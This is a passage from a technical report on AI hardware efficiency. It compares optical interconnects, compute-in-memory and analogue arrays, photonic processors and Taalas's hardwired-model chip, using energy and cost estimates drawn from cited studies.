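*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) helps explain why the gain varies so much. Its experiments spread the experts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over 8 or 64 GPUs in one rack, so that each GPU held 48 or 6 experts. With 128 tokens per GPU, an expert layer took 182 microseconds on 8 GPUs and 103 on 64, because each GPU had fewer weights to load. Using more GPUs did not help with one token per GPU, since each GPU used only a few experts either way. It also did not help with very large batches, because arithmetic took most of the time and the amount per GPU stayed the same.

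The number of experts also limits this benefit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 384 experts per layer, so a domain of 384 GPUs would already have just one of a layer's experts on each GPU. Madhavan and colleagues count between 64 and 896 experts in current mixture-of-experts models, fewer than the 1,152 GPUs in their optical domain. Operators could use the remaining GPUs to split long prompts or run further copies of the model, but neither requires such fast links to every other GPU.

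Spreading a model's experts over slow links can make it less energy-efficient. *PALS* (2026) reports that tokens per joule fell for every model tested as its experts spread across more servers, most steeply for models that communicate the most. Fast optical links would avoid some of this loss, but developers would also have to adapt their software. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) found that existing methods for running these models often work poorly on 72-GPU racks.

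### What companies have shipped and plan to ship

Outside Google, optics still mainly connects one scale-up domain to another. In November 2026, the cloud company Lambda announced that it had linked more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with Nvidia's co-packaged switches. Lambda and Nvidia call this the first large deployment of the technology for production AI work (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The switches connect racks of 72 GPUs, and the links inside each rack are still copper. TechNews' *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* (2026) puts the saving at 3 kilowatts per rack. If that means a rack of 72 GPUs, which together draw about 100 kilowatts, the saving is at most 3 per cent of the rack's power.

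Nvidia's next step is to extend the scale-up domain itself:

| System | GPUs in one domain | Links within racks | Links between racks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | Copper | – | On sale |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576, in 8 racks | Copper | Probably co-packaged optics | Planned, in test volumes |
| Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152, in 8 racks | Probably copper | Co-packaged optics | Planned for 2028 |

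Patel and colleagues expect significant volumes only with NVL1152. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said this system will be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics), but Patel and colleagues expect copper to remain within its racks because optics is still costly and hard to manufacture. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that bandwidth per rack will rise from about 130 terabytes per second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman. That is nearly an eightfold increase, but if the number of GPUs per rack doubles to 144, each GPU gets only about four times as much.

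Optics on the accelerator is further away. Lightmatter expects to ship its first co-packaged parts in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, Photonics Online reported that Nvidia has a prototype with optics closer to the computing chip (*NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer*). Google added two more TPU systems to its range in November (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*).

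The optical wafer that Cerebras is developing could help its machines more than optics helps GPUs, because the external links on Cerebras machines are so slow. If it made those links ten times faster, about 2,300 wafers could train a model together at full speed with batches of 16 million tokens, up from about 230. It would not increase the arithmetic each wafer does per dollar.

### Lasers and cost

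Silicon doesn't emit light, so lasers need other materials, such as indium phosphide. Frederic Gardes, a professor of silicon photonics at the University of Southampton, calls lasers "the weakest link". China controls about 80 percent of the supply of these materials, and two leading laser makers, Lumentum and Coherent, have sold their output years in advance, according to Tom's Hardware.

Lasers also fail more often than copper connections. A technician can swap a failed pluggable module in minutes, but Bayvel warns that a failed laser inside a package could mean replacing the whole board. Nvidia and Lightmatter avoid this by keeping the lasers in separate, replaceable units. Nvidia claims its co-packaged links run five times longer without interruption than ordinary Ethernet equipment. If that holds in large clusters, co-packaged optics would be more reliable than pluggable modules, though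 not necessarily more reliable than copper.

In March 2025, Huang said that each GPU needed about six pluggable transceivers at $1,000 apiece, Fierce Network reported. A B200 costs roughly $62,000 as part of a complete system, so even free transceivers would reduce the combined cost by only about 9 per cent. Pluggable modules are much less practical for scale-up links because those links carry far more data. Nvidia said in 2024 that using them within its 72-GPU rack would have taken 20 kilowatts of the rack's 120-kilowatt power budget. Patel and colleagues found that pluggable modules also made an earlier 576-GPU design too expensive. Huawei has nevertheless announced a 384-accelerator domain that uses them throughout, accepting the extra power use in return for a larger domain.

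### The gain for a whole system

The most credible estimate for training is Tithi and colleagues' range of 1.3 to 1.6 times, because they checked their model against real systems and don't work for an optics company. The gain per dollar could be smaller, depending on the price of co-packaged optics. A threefold gain is possible for long prompts or for models with many small experts, but none of the evidence supports a tenfold gain from optical links alone.

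Links would matter more if chips became much faster. Suppose communication takes 29 per cent of a training run, as in the model with 1.8 trillion parameters on 64-GPU domains. By Amdahl's law, making everything else ten times faster would make the run only 2.8 times faster. If optics also made communication four times faster, the run would be seven times faster.

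## What can computing inside or beside memory gain?

Multiplying each weight inside the memory that stores it can cut energy use more than 200-fold when a chip serves one user. With 256 users, the saving falls to about twofold because they share the energy used to fetch each weight. Analogue memory arrays could also make the multiplication itself use less energy, but their errors still reduce language models' accuracy, and the arrays are poorly suited to training.

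### Why the gain depends on batch size

By the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, reading a 16-bit weight from DRAM takes about 80 picojoules (pJ), while the multiplication and addition that use it take 0.3 pJ. If B users share the reading, the energy per weight for each user is

energy = 80/B + 0.3 pJ

A machine that never had to fetch the weight would use only the 0.3 pJ.

| Batch size | Fetch, per user | Arithmetic, per user | Saving from removing the fetch |
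|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 pJ | 0.3 pJ | 268 times |
| 8 | 10 pJ | 0.3 pJ | 34 times |
| 30 | 2.7 pJ | 0.3 pJ | 10 times |
| 256 | 0.31 pJ | 0.3 pJ | 2 times |
| 4,000 | 0.02 pJ | 0.3 pJ | 1.07 times |

The saving reaches tenfold only in batches of about 30 or fewer. Operators usually prefer larger batches, so the biggest savings apply to services that sell speed and to devices with a single user, such as phones.

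Real chips would save less, because they also use energy for control circuits and for moving data around the chip. At full speed the H100 uses about 1.4 pJ for a multiplication and an addition. With that figure in place of 0.3 pJ, removing the fetch cuts energy use 57-fold for one user but only 1.2-fold for 256 users.

Key-value caches are an exception, because each user has a separate one. If 256 users share a copy of Llama 3 70B, each token takes 0.022 joules for one user's share of reading the weights and 0.021 joules for the arithmetic. Reading that user's cache takes another 0.05 joules with 4,000 tokens of text, or 1.7 joules with 128,000. With long texts, computing in memory could therefore save much more energy on attention, which reads the cache, than on reading the weights.

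### Arithmetic units inside DRAM

The many banks in a DRAM chip can together read far more data than the chip's external connections can carry. Samsung's HBM-PIM puts an arithmetic unit next to each pair of banks to use this internal bandwidth. SK hynix's AiM puts multipliers and adders beside every bank of a graphics memory chip. The main processor sends inputs and gets back sums, so the weights never leave the memory. This removes only part of the 80 pJ, because the banks still have to read their cells.

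These units are slow at arithmetic. AiM does one trillion operations per second while reading one terabyte of data per second, or one operation per byte. That is just enough to decode for one user with 16-bit weights, so serving two users takes twice as long. An H100 can do 295 operations per byte, and matching its peak speed would take about 990 AiM chips.

Patel and Singh report that AiMX, a prototype system built from these chips, generates about 330 tokens per second for one user on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model. That is faster than one H100 could run the model for a single user, because the H100's memory bandwidth would limit it to 250 tokens per second. The newer B300 has enough bandwidth for about 600.

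Researchers have mostly concluded that memory that can compute should handle attention while a GPU does the rest. On a model with 175 billion parameters, one such design, AttAcc, was up to 2.81 times as fast and up to 2.67 times as energy-efficient as a conventional system with the same amount of memory. Another, NeuPIMs, lets the processor and the memory compute at the same time instead of taking turns.

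The gains may be smaller on newer models. GPT-3, which also has 175 billion parameters, needs a 19-gigabyte cache for 4,000 tokens of text, while Llama 3 70B needs 1.3 gigabytes. Llama's cache is smaller partly because eight attention heads share each cached number. This sharing also requires eight operations for each byte read, so on AiM the arithmetic would take eight times as long as reading the data.

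Arithmetic units also take up space that could hold memory cells, and manufacturing processes designed for DRAM make slow logic. Giving up capacity is expensive at the moment because HBM is in short supply, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027. Designers can avoid losing capacity by putting the arithmetic units on a separate logic chip at the base of the memory stack, but the units then get less of the memory's internal bandwidth.

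### Memory stacked on the processor

Designers can also leave the arithmetic in the processor and place the memory directly on top of it. Data from HBM must cross the processor's edge, while memory on top can connect anywhere on its surface. *A3D-MoE* (2025) puts the spacing of such vertical connections at under 5 micrometres, which leaves room for at least 40,000 per square millimetre.

Shorter connections save energy as well. If stacking cut the energy needed to read DRAM from 5 pJ per bit to 1, fetching a 16-bit weight would take 16 pJ. Total energy use would fall 4.9-fold with one user and 1.7-fold with 256 users. Computing in memory could save more in theory, but with stacking the processor keeps its full arithmetic speed, so the same machine can still serve large batches.

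Heat is the main difficulty. DRAM cells lose their charge faster when hot, and a GPU like the B300 gives off 1,400 watts. SRAM tolerates heat better, and AMD already sells processors with extra SRAM, called V-Cache, stacked on them. But SRAM holds much less data than DRAM.

*ThAME* (Dhingra, Pal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stacked machine for mixture-of-experts models, combining DRAM with memory that keeps its data without power. It reports up to 15.7 times the speed and 9.8 times the energy efficiency of competing designs. These are best cases for a machine that nobody has built, so they are weak evidence for a tenfold gain over the GPU racks on sale.

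### Digital multiplication inside SRAM

Moving data takes energy even within a chip. *AI-on-Chip Systems*, a general overview, says that fetching an 8-bit weight from SRAM outside a processor core can take more than ten times as much energy as the multiplication that uses it. Digital in-memory designs place multipliers and adders among the SRAM cells, so the weights stay in place while the inputs move to them.

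Bowen, Regev and colleagues (2023), in *Analog, In-memory Compute Architectures for Artificial Intelligence*, express the energy per operation as

energy = (energy per memory access)/(operations per access) + energy of the arithmetic

In-memory designs reduce the energy used to fetch data, but the arithmetic still uses as much energy as on any other digital chip. If a fetch uses ten times as much energy as a multiplication, removing it cuts the total energy elevenfold when the chip uses each weight once, but only 1.3-fold when 32 users share the fetch. Conventional accelerators already get much of this benefit, because their matrix units reuse each number many times. Bowen and colleagues even class Google's TPU as a near-memory device.

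The startup d-Matrix makes accelerators of this type. Its Corsair card, announced in 2024, has 2 gigabytes of SRAM, so holding Llama 3 70B in SRAM at 8 bits per weight would take 35 cards, not counting caches. The card also has ordinary DRAM for larger models, but it has to move weights stored there before computing with them. Digital in-memory chips therefore have the same shortage of capacity as the SRAM-based machines from Groq and Cerebras, but unlike analogue arrays, they calculate exactly.

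### How analogue arrays multiply

An analogue array stores each weight as the conductance of a device where a row wire crosses a column wire. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents from all the devices in a column add up on the column's wire. So an array of 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiplications in one step. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

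Converters have to turn digital inputs into analogue signals and turn the column currents back into numbers. Bowen and colleagues show that this cost shrinks as arrays grow:

energy per operation = (energy per input conversion)/(number of columns) + (energy per output conversion)/(number of rows)

In the 512 by 512 array, each conversion's energy is spread over 512 multiplications. But if the chip has to load new weights for every input, the formula gains a third term, the energy of writing a weight, which a larger array does not reduce. The only way to reduce it per multiplication is to reuse the weights for many inputs, which again requires large batches.

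Precision limits the savings too. An exact sum of 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights can take 21 bits. Output converters that precise would use far too much energy and area, so designers typically choose 4 to 8 bits and accept rounding errors. The memory devices also add errors, because programming them is imprecise, reading them is noisy and their conductance drifts over time.

### IBM's measurements in 2023

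In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the promised efficiency real chips deliver. Their arrays used phase-change memory, in which heat switches a material between a conducting and a resistive state. They spread a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights over five chips, using about three devices per weight. The share of words the network got wrong rose from 7.5 to 9.3 per cent in the best configuration. In a slightly less accurate configuration, a week of drift added 0.4 percentage points to the error rate.

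An array alone peaked at 20 trillion operations per joule. Communication and unused parts of the arrays reduced this to 7.1 trillion across the five chips. The researchers estimated that a complete system, including the digital circuits that the chips lacked, would achieve 6.9 trillion.

Nvidia's B300 peaks at 9.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. Comparing at 4 bits is fair because analogue weights have an effective precision of about 4 bits. But if a B300 running at full power served a single user, its memory bandwidth would limit it to about 0.023 trillion operations per joule, a 300th of IBM's figure. IBM used an older 14-nanometre process, so newer analogue chips might do better.

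Ambrogio and colleagues cite an earlier simulation that predicted 40 to 140 times the efficiency of the A100, a leading GPU from 2020. If GPUs have improved by 40 per cent a year since then, the predicted advantage is now 5 to 19 times. The simulation also relied on design assumptions that nobody had yet demonstrated in hardware.

IBM had a better accuracy result with another chip, the 64-core HERMES. It exactly matched the software version's accuracy on one network that used all its cores, according to *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age*.

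### Language models on analogue hardware

In 2025, IBM researchers ran a small transformer, ALBERT, on a single phase-change chip. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* describes this as the first analogue hardware demonstration of a meaningfully large transformer. The model has 7.1 million weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3 70B.

For larger models, researchers have either simulated analogue chips or run only some layers on them. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) simulated circuits that handle only attention. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated arrays that hold the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Beyond Autoregression*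 (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used 16 real chips with flash memory to calculate the matrix products of 8-billion-parameter models, and did everything else digitally.

| Work | Model | Digital result | Analogue result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* | ALBERT, 7.1 million weights | – | 1.8% lower on average | Measured on one chip |
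| Leroux and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 55.1% | 51.7% | Simulated |
| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4, 14 billion | 74.4% | 27.0%, or 72.2% with correction | Simulated |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 74.8% | 51.2% | Matrix products measured on chips |
| Feng and colleagues | LLaDA-8B | 70.2% | 62.8% | Matrix products measured on chips |

The percentages come from different tests, so only the drop within each row is meaningful. Without correction, Phi-4's score falls almost to the 25 per cent that random guessing would get on four-option questions.

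Much of this loss comes from a few unusually large values. A 6-bit converter distinguishes 64 levels. If its range must run from −100 to 100 to fit one large output, the levels are about 3 apart, and outputs near 1 are mostly lost. Karfakis and Gupta avoid this by multiplying the weights by a fixed matrix that spreads large values evenly over many columns, then undoing the change digitally. They also subtract the average input and add its known contribution back later. These steps add less than 1 per cent to the number of operations and need no retraining.

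The method works best on larger models. With 6-bit and 8-bit converters, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 came within 4 percentage points of their normal accuracy, while models with 1 to 2 billion parameters lost more. This is encouraging because most earlier studies covered models of only 1 to 3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). But Karfakis and Gupta tested the method only in simulation and did not estimate a whole system's energy use.

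Retraining a model with simulated noise can instead teach it to tolerate errors. On two small language models, this gave slightly better results than the correction did, but it required training on billions of tokens.

Feng and colleagues instead looked for a type of model that tolerates errors. Llama writes one token at a time, so a wrong token affects everything after it. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, starts with blanks and fills them in over many steps, leaving uncertain words until it has more context. Using 512 steps instead of 256 raised its accuracy on the chips to 71.2 per cent, compared with 74.1 per cent when computed digitally, but doubled the time and energy.

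Their chips' errors amounted to about 15 per cent of each weight. They estimate that Llama 3 8B could tolerate errors of about 3 per cent, and LLaDA about 9 per cent, before either loses 2 per cent of its performance.

Feng and colleagues report 1.6 joules per answer for LLaDA with 256 steps, but this figure probably leaves out much of the work. The model normally recalculates the whole text at every step. For a text of just 100 tokens, 1.6 joules would imply about 260 trillion operations per joule, 20 times as many as the most efficient of IBM's chips.

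Leroux and colleagues report an even larger advantage, with attention using 1/70,000 of the energy it uses on an H100. By their numbers, the H100 used about 5 millijoules for one step of GPT-2's attention. Reading the cache from DRAM would take only about 0.13 millijoules, so the GPU probably spent most of its energy idling because the task was far too small to keep it busy. Digital control used about two-thirds of the energy consumed by their own hardware.

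### The area a large model needs

Analogue arrays avoid fetching weights only if they hold the whole model. IBM's 2023 analogue chip holds 17.8 million weights, so Llama 3 70B would need about 3,900 chips and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 90,000. Denser memory would lower the chip count, but most of the arrays would still be idle when running a mixture-of-experts model, since each token uses only a few experts.

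Caches have the same problem. In the layout by Leroux and colleagues, one attention head with 1,024 tokens takes up half a square millimetre. At that density, the cache for one Llama 3 70B user with 4,000 tokens would cover about 2,600 square millimetres, three times the area of the largest chip that can be printed in one exposure. Other researchers have demonstrated cells about eight times smaller, and designers could stack them in layers. But a user with 128,000 tokens would need 32 times as much space as one with 4,000.

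Analogue arrays built from SRAM usually load parts of the model in turn, so they still have to fetch weights. The startup EnCharge builds arrays that add up charge on capacitors next to SRAM cells, which is more precise than adding currents from memory devices. If such an array did arithmetic for a tenth of the usual energy, including the converters, the total energy for fetching and arithmetic would hardly change when serving one user. It would fall 1.8-fold in a batch of 256 and 6.4-fold in a batch of 4,000. Analogue SRAM therefore suits prefill and large batches, where in-memory designs that only remove the fetch gain least.

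### What buyers can get

Most of these designs are still prototypes or serve small markets. UPMEM ships memory modules with simple general-purpose processors beside ordinary DRAM. Samsung designed HBM-PIM to be a drop-in replacement for standard HBM and to run existing AI software unchanged. In 2025, EnCharge announced its first chip, designed for laptops and workstations. IBM's phase-change chips remain research devices.

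Qualcomm plans to release the AI250, a data-centre accelerator that computes near memory, in 2027, and claims it will have more than ten times the effective memory bandwidth. The comparison may be with the company's current AI200, which uses a type of DRAM that is cheaper and slower than the HBM in AI GPUs. If so, the AI250's bandwidth advantage over those GPUs would be much smaller than tenfold.

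Measurements are scarce and mostly come from the hardware's developers. They tend to cover one user, a small model or part of a calculation, rather than a complete system serving a large model.

### Training

These designs can save much less in training. A chip that processes 4,000 tokens each time it reads the weights would save only about 6 per cent if it didn't have to read them. Arithmetic units in DRAM would be far too slow for the rest of the work.

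More efficient analogue arithmetic could help more, but training has to change the weights at every step. Phase-change memory takes a lot of time and energy to program and eventually wears out, so Ambrogio and colleagues conclude that such systems need all their weights in place before they start computing. Individual weight updates can also be too small for a device to register.

Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, adapt a language model by leaving its original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. They accumulate small updates until they are large enough to program. The method improved fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion parameters under noisy conditions, but it only works on models that have already been trained.

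Arrays that store weights as electric charge are easier to rewrite, but the charge leaks away. The silicon cells that Leroux and colleagues simulated lose most of it within about 5 milliseconds. Mamaluy and colleagues think that cells with two transistors and a capacitor could eventually reduce the energy per operation to between 1 and 100 femtojoules, at most a hundredth of their estimate for current systems. That would be enough for a tenfold gain in training if the rest of the system didn't limit it, but it requires new transistors designed for analogue work. For now, Mamaluy and colleagues consider GPUs and TPUs the better choice for training large models.

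## Could computing with light, or a model built into a chip, gain more?

A chip with one language model built into it has generated text for a single user about eight times as fast as a wafer-scale chip running the same model. It uses far less energy per token than a GPU serving one user, but perhaps still a third as much as a GPU serving a full batch. It can never run a different model. Processors that multiply with light could cut energy use a hundredfold, according to some of their designers, but the prototypes with published efficiency figures still do fewer operations per joule than a GPU.

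### How light multiplies

If a lamp shines at half its full brightness and a filter lets 40 per cent of the light through, the light that emerges is at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of full brightness, so the filter has multiplied two numbers. Microsoft's analogue optical computer, which Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) describe in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, does 256 of these multiplications at once. It has sixteen tiny LEDs, and the brightness of each represents one input. Lenses spread each LED's light across one row of a 16 × 16 grid, where each cell dims the light in proportion to a weight. A detector for each column then adds up the light from its 16 cells.

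Brightness can't be negative, so the machine uses one grid for positive weights and another for negative ones, then subtracts the second result from the first. Some other processors can represent signs directly, by guiding light through channels on a chip so that the waves reinforce or cancel each other.

In optical arrays, as in electronic analogue ones, the energy per multiplication falls as the array grows, because each conversion serves a whole row or column. But the wires in an electronic array get longer as it grows and take more energy to charge. Optical arrays carry signals as light, which doesn't require charging wires, so designers hope to make them much larger.

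Photonic chips would have to be very large to match current GPUs in operations per joule. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip with nine inputs and three outputs. Its projected performance is 54 billion operations per second at 2.5 watts, or 0.022 trillion operations per joule, and most of that energy goes into the electronics around the optics. If each input and output takes an equal share of the power, an n × n version would do about 0.0048n trillion operations per joule. It would need about 670 inputs and 670 outputs to match the 3.2 trillion 8-bit operations per joule of Nvidia's B300, and about 6,700 of each for a tenfold gain.

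### What limits optical processors

Computing with light takes much more energy at higher precision. In the model in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), each extra bit doubles the energy the converters use, so going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 16. Each extra bit of output also doubles the laser power needed. The laser must also make up for lost light. Meyer and colleagues lost about 60 per cent of their light at the joins between the fibres and the chip alone.

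Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes two ways to get more accuracy from the same converters. The company's processor gives each block of numbers a shared scale factor, as GPUs do with 4-bit numbers. It also amplifies each analogue sum before converting it, so that small differences survive the rounding, though the largest sums may then go out of range.

Optical parts are also big. One of Lightmatter's 128 × 128 cores measures 14 by 25 millimetres (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). It holds 16,384 weights, so Llama 3 8B would need about 490,000 cores to hold all its weights at once. In practice, an optical processor like this has to keep loading weights from ordinary memory, which takes as much energy as it does on a GPU.

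More energy-efficient arithmetic would therefore save little energy for a single user and much more in large batches, as with analogue arrays built from SRAM. Optical processors could help prefill and training much more than decode, if they were precise enough.

Attention causes a further problem because it multiplies two sets of numbers that both change with the text. Some optical processors can't change their weights fast enough to keep up. Those built from meshes of interferometers need a separate calculation to find the right settings. Zhu and colleagues say this can take 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a 12 × 12 matrix. Newer designs send in both sets of numbers as fast-changing light, but they must convert both sets every time.

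Neural networks also need nonlinear steps between the multiplications, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Light beams normally pass through each other without interacting, so most designs do these steps electronically. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a chip that does them optically, but only for a small network.

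### What the prototypes have achieved

In 2025, *Nature* published papers on two of the most advanced optical processors. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) presented Lightmatter's processor, and *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) presented Lightelligence's PACE. The table compares them with other recent prototypes, including a programmable optical chip described in *LightIN* (2026). The PACE figures come from a paper by its makers, *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026).

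| Processor | Array | Precision | Operations per joule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit block format | 0.82 trillion | Images, text, Atari games |
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 7.6 bits | – | Optimisation problems |
| Microsoft | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | 500 trillion (projected for a larger machine) | Small images, curves, optimisation |
| Meyer and colleagues | 9 × 3 | 11% average error | 0.022 trillion (from projected power) | Handwritten digits, small photos |
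| *LightIN* | 4 × 4 | 6.2 bits | 1.1 trillion | Small images |
| Nvidia B300, for comparison | – | 16 bits / 8 bits | 1.6 trillion / 3.2 trillion | – |

Lightmatter's processor is the most relevant to AI because it ran standard networks without retraining them. On a small image-recognition task it reached 97.8 per cent of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It also ran BERT, an early language model mainly used to analyse text, and generated some literary text. It did 65.5 trillion operations per second using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, which is about half as many operations per joule as a B300 does at 16 bits. Its control chips use an old 12-nanometre process, so a newer version might catch up. But Lightmatter now says it is "fully committed" to linking chips together, and that moving data would still use energy even if arithmetic used none.

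PACE does a different job, feeding its output back in as the next input every few nanoseconds until the values settle. Dumé reports that this made it 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems on one kind of optimisation problem. Its inputs can only be light or dark, so we can infer little about language models from this result.

In the processor that Meyer and colleagues built, a single pass has an average error of 19 per cent. Averaging four passes reduces the error to 11 per cent but cuts the speed to a quarter. With averaging, the chip recognised 98 per cent of handwritten digits but only 72 per cent of small colour photos, in a test of 400.

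The largest of the new arrays, from the startup Opticore, is 256 × 256. In *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*, Hamerly reports up to 7-bit precision at 20 billion samples per second for this design. If every crossing point worked at that rate, the chip would do 2.6 quadrillion operations per second, slightly more than an H100 at 8 bits. But the modulators in the experiment had only 64 channels, so this is the chip's potential speed, not its measured speed.

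### Microsoft's hundredfold projection

Microsoft's computer avoids many of the conversions between analogue and digital. It runs "equilibrium" networks, which send their output back through the same weights until the result stops changing. The signal stays analogue throughout. Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds and pulls the signal back towards the answer, which corrects some of the noise.

The prototype needs about nine passes, or 180 nanoseconds, per answer, but Kalinin and colleagues measured the result over 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise, so the machine did roughly 0.7 billion useful operations per second. It could handle a model with 4,096 weights by running 16 small networks in turn.

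The projected machine would hold 100 million weights in 25 modules, each about 4 centimetres across. At two billion passes per second, it would do 400 quadrillion operations per second with 800 watts, or 500 trillion per joule. That is more than 150 times the B300's 8-bit figure, but reaching it would require parts ten times as fast as the prototype's LEDs and a grid with thousands of times as many weights as the prototype's. A model with 70 billion weights would need 17,500 of these modules, and the model would have to be a type that reuses its weights many times.

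Zhu and colleagues are more cautious about optical computing as a whole. They simulated complete systems, including converters and memory, and found that one of three designs was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. The other two lost much of their advantage to the surrounding electronics. Zhu and colleagues also warn that published efficiency figures for optical chips often leave out lasers, converters or control circuits.

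### A language model built into a chip

Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, builds chips from ordinary digital circuits, but the model on each chip can't be changed. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The factory writes the weights into read-only memory as part of the chip's wiring, while separate SRAM holds the key-value caches and small adapters for fine-tuning, according to 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026).

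Read-only memory is much denser than SRAM. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites designs in which a rewritable cell takes more than ten times the area of a read-only one. The HC1 has about 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. That is fewer than seven per weight, while SRAM would need 18 just to store a 3-bit weight. The chip also needs no HBM, advanced packaging or liquid cooling.

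The HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, on texts with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives speeds of about 2,000 for Cerebras and about 600 for Groq on the same model. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports Taalas's claim that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. That implies about 230 tokens per second for the H200, which suggests that the H200 used 16-bit weights. A B300 with 4-bit weights could read the whole model 2,000 times per second, so the HC1's lead over one such GPU might be closer to ninefold.

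Taalas used a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which made the model's answers somewhat worse. Its next chip, the HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers.

The energy saving depends on batch size. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts the HC1's power at about 200 watts, which works out to 12 millijoules per token. The table compares this with upper limits for a B300 running the same model at its full 1,400 watts, with 4-bit weights and 16-bit caches.

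| | Tokens per second, whole chip | Energy per token | Relative to HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, one user | 17,000 | 12 mJ | 1 |
| B300, one user | 2,000 | 700 mJ | 60 times |
| B300, about 1,400 users with 1,500 tokens of text each | 40,000 | 35 mJ | 3 times |

Real GPUs fall short of these limits, and the HC1 might do better if it can serve several users at once, so the gap in a full batch could be wider than threefold. But at 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule, which only matches an H100's peak at 16 bits. Nearly all of its advantage comes from not having to fetch weights, and GPUs get much of that benefit by sharing each fetch between users.

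Wright and colleagues point out that fixed weights don't reduce the work of reading caches. Even a chip the size of the HC1, filled entirely with SRAM at the density of Cerebras's WSE-3, would hold only about 1.5 gigabytes, enough for about 11,000 tokens of Llama's cache. Coding agents often work with nearly 100,000 tokens.

Larger models need many chips. Taalas aims to fit about 20 billion weights on each HC2, so a trillion-parameter model would take about 50. Zuhair's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports a claim of 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips. R1 has about 670 billion weights, so each chip would have to hold about 22 billion, nearly three times what the HC1 holds. The claimed speed is therefore probably a projection for the HC2. Bajic wrote in *The path to ubiquitous AI* in February 2026 that Taalas planned to deploy a frontier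 model on the HC2 in winter.

The startup Etched took a less extreme approach with Sohu, a chip it announced in 2024. Sohu fixes the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in hardware but keeps the weights in HBM, so it can run new transformers. Fixing the structure removes some control circuits, but the chip still has to fetch all the same weights, so the design should help prefill and large batches more than a single user.

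### When a fixed chip pays for itself

A fixed chip has to earn back its design cost before its model goes out of date:

tokens to break even = design cost/(GPU cost per token − fixed chip's cost per token)

Bajic says Taalas spent $30 million to develop its first product. Suppose that is the design cost, and that running the HC1 costs 1 cent per million tokens. A busy chip produces 0.54 trillion tokens a year, so the chip, its power and its housing would together cost about $5,400 a year. The first two GPU costs in the table are the earlier estimates for Llama 3 8B on an H100, and the third is an assumption for newer GPUs.

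| GPU cost per million tokens | Tokens to break even | HC1 chips needed to reach this in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.66 (one user) | 11 trillion | 21 |
| $0.11 (full batch) | 300 trillion | 560 |
| $0.02 (newer GPU, full batch) | 3,000 trillion | 5,600 |

If a better model replaces Llama after six months, Taalas would need twice as many chips to break even. It can easily recover the design cost from customers who pay for speed, but needs a very popular model to recover it from those who only want cheap tokens.

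Later models should cost less to prepare because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. But a model that needs 50 chips also needs 50 versions of those two layers, because each chip holds different weights. At an assumed $1 million per version, that is $50 million for each new model.

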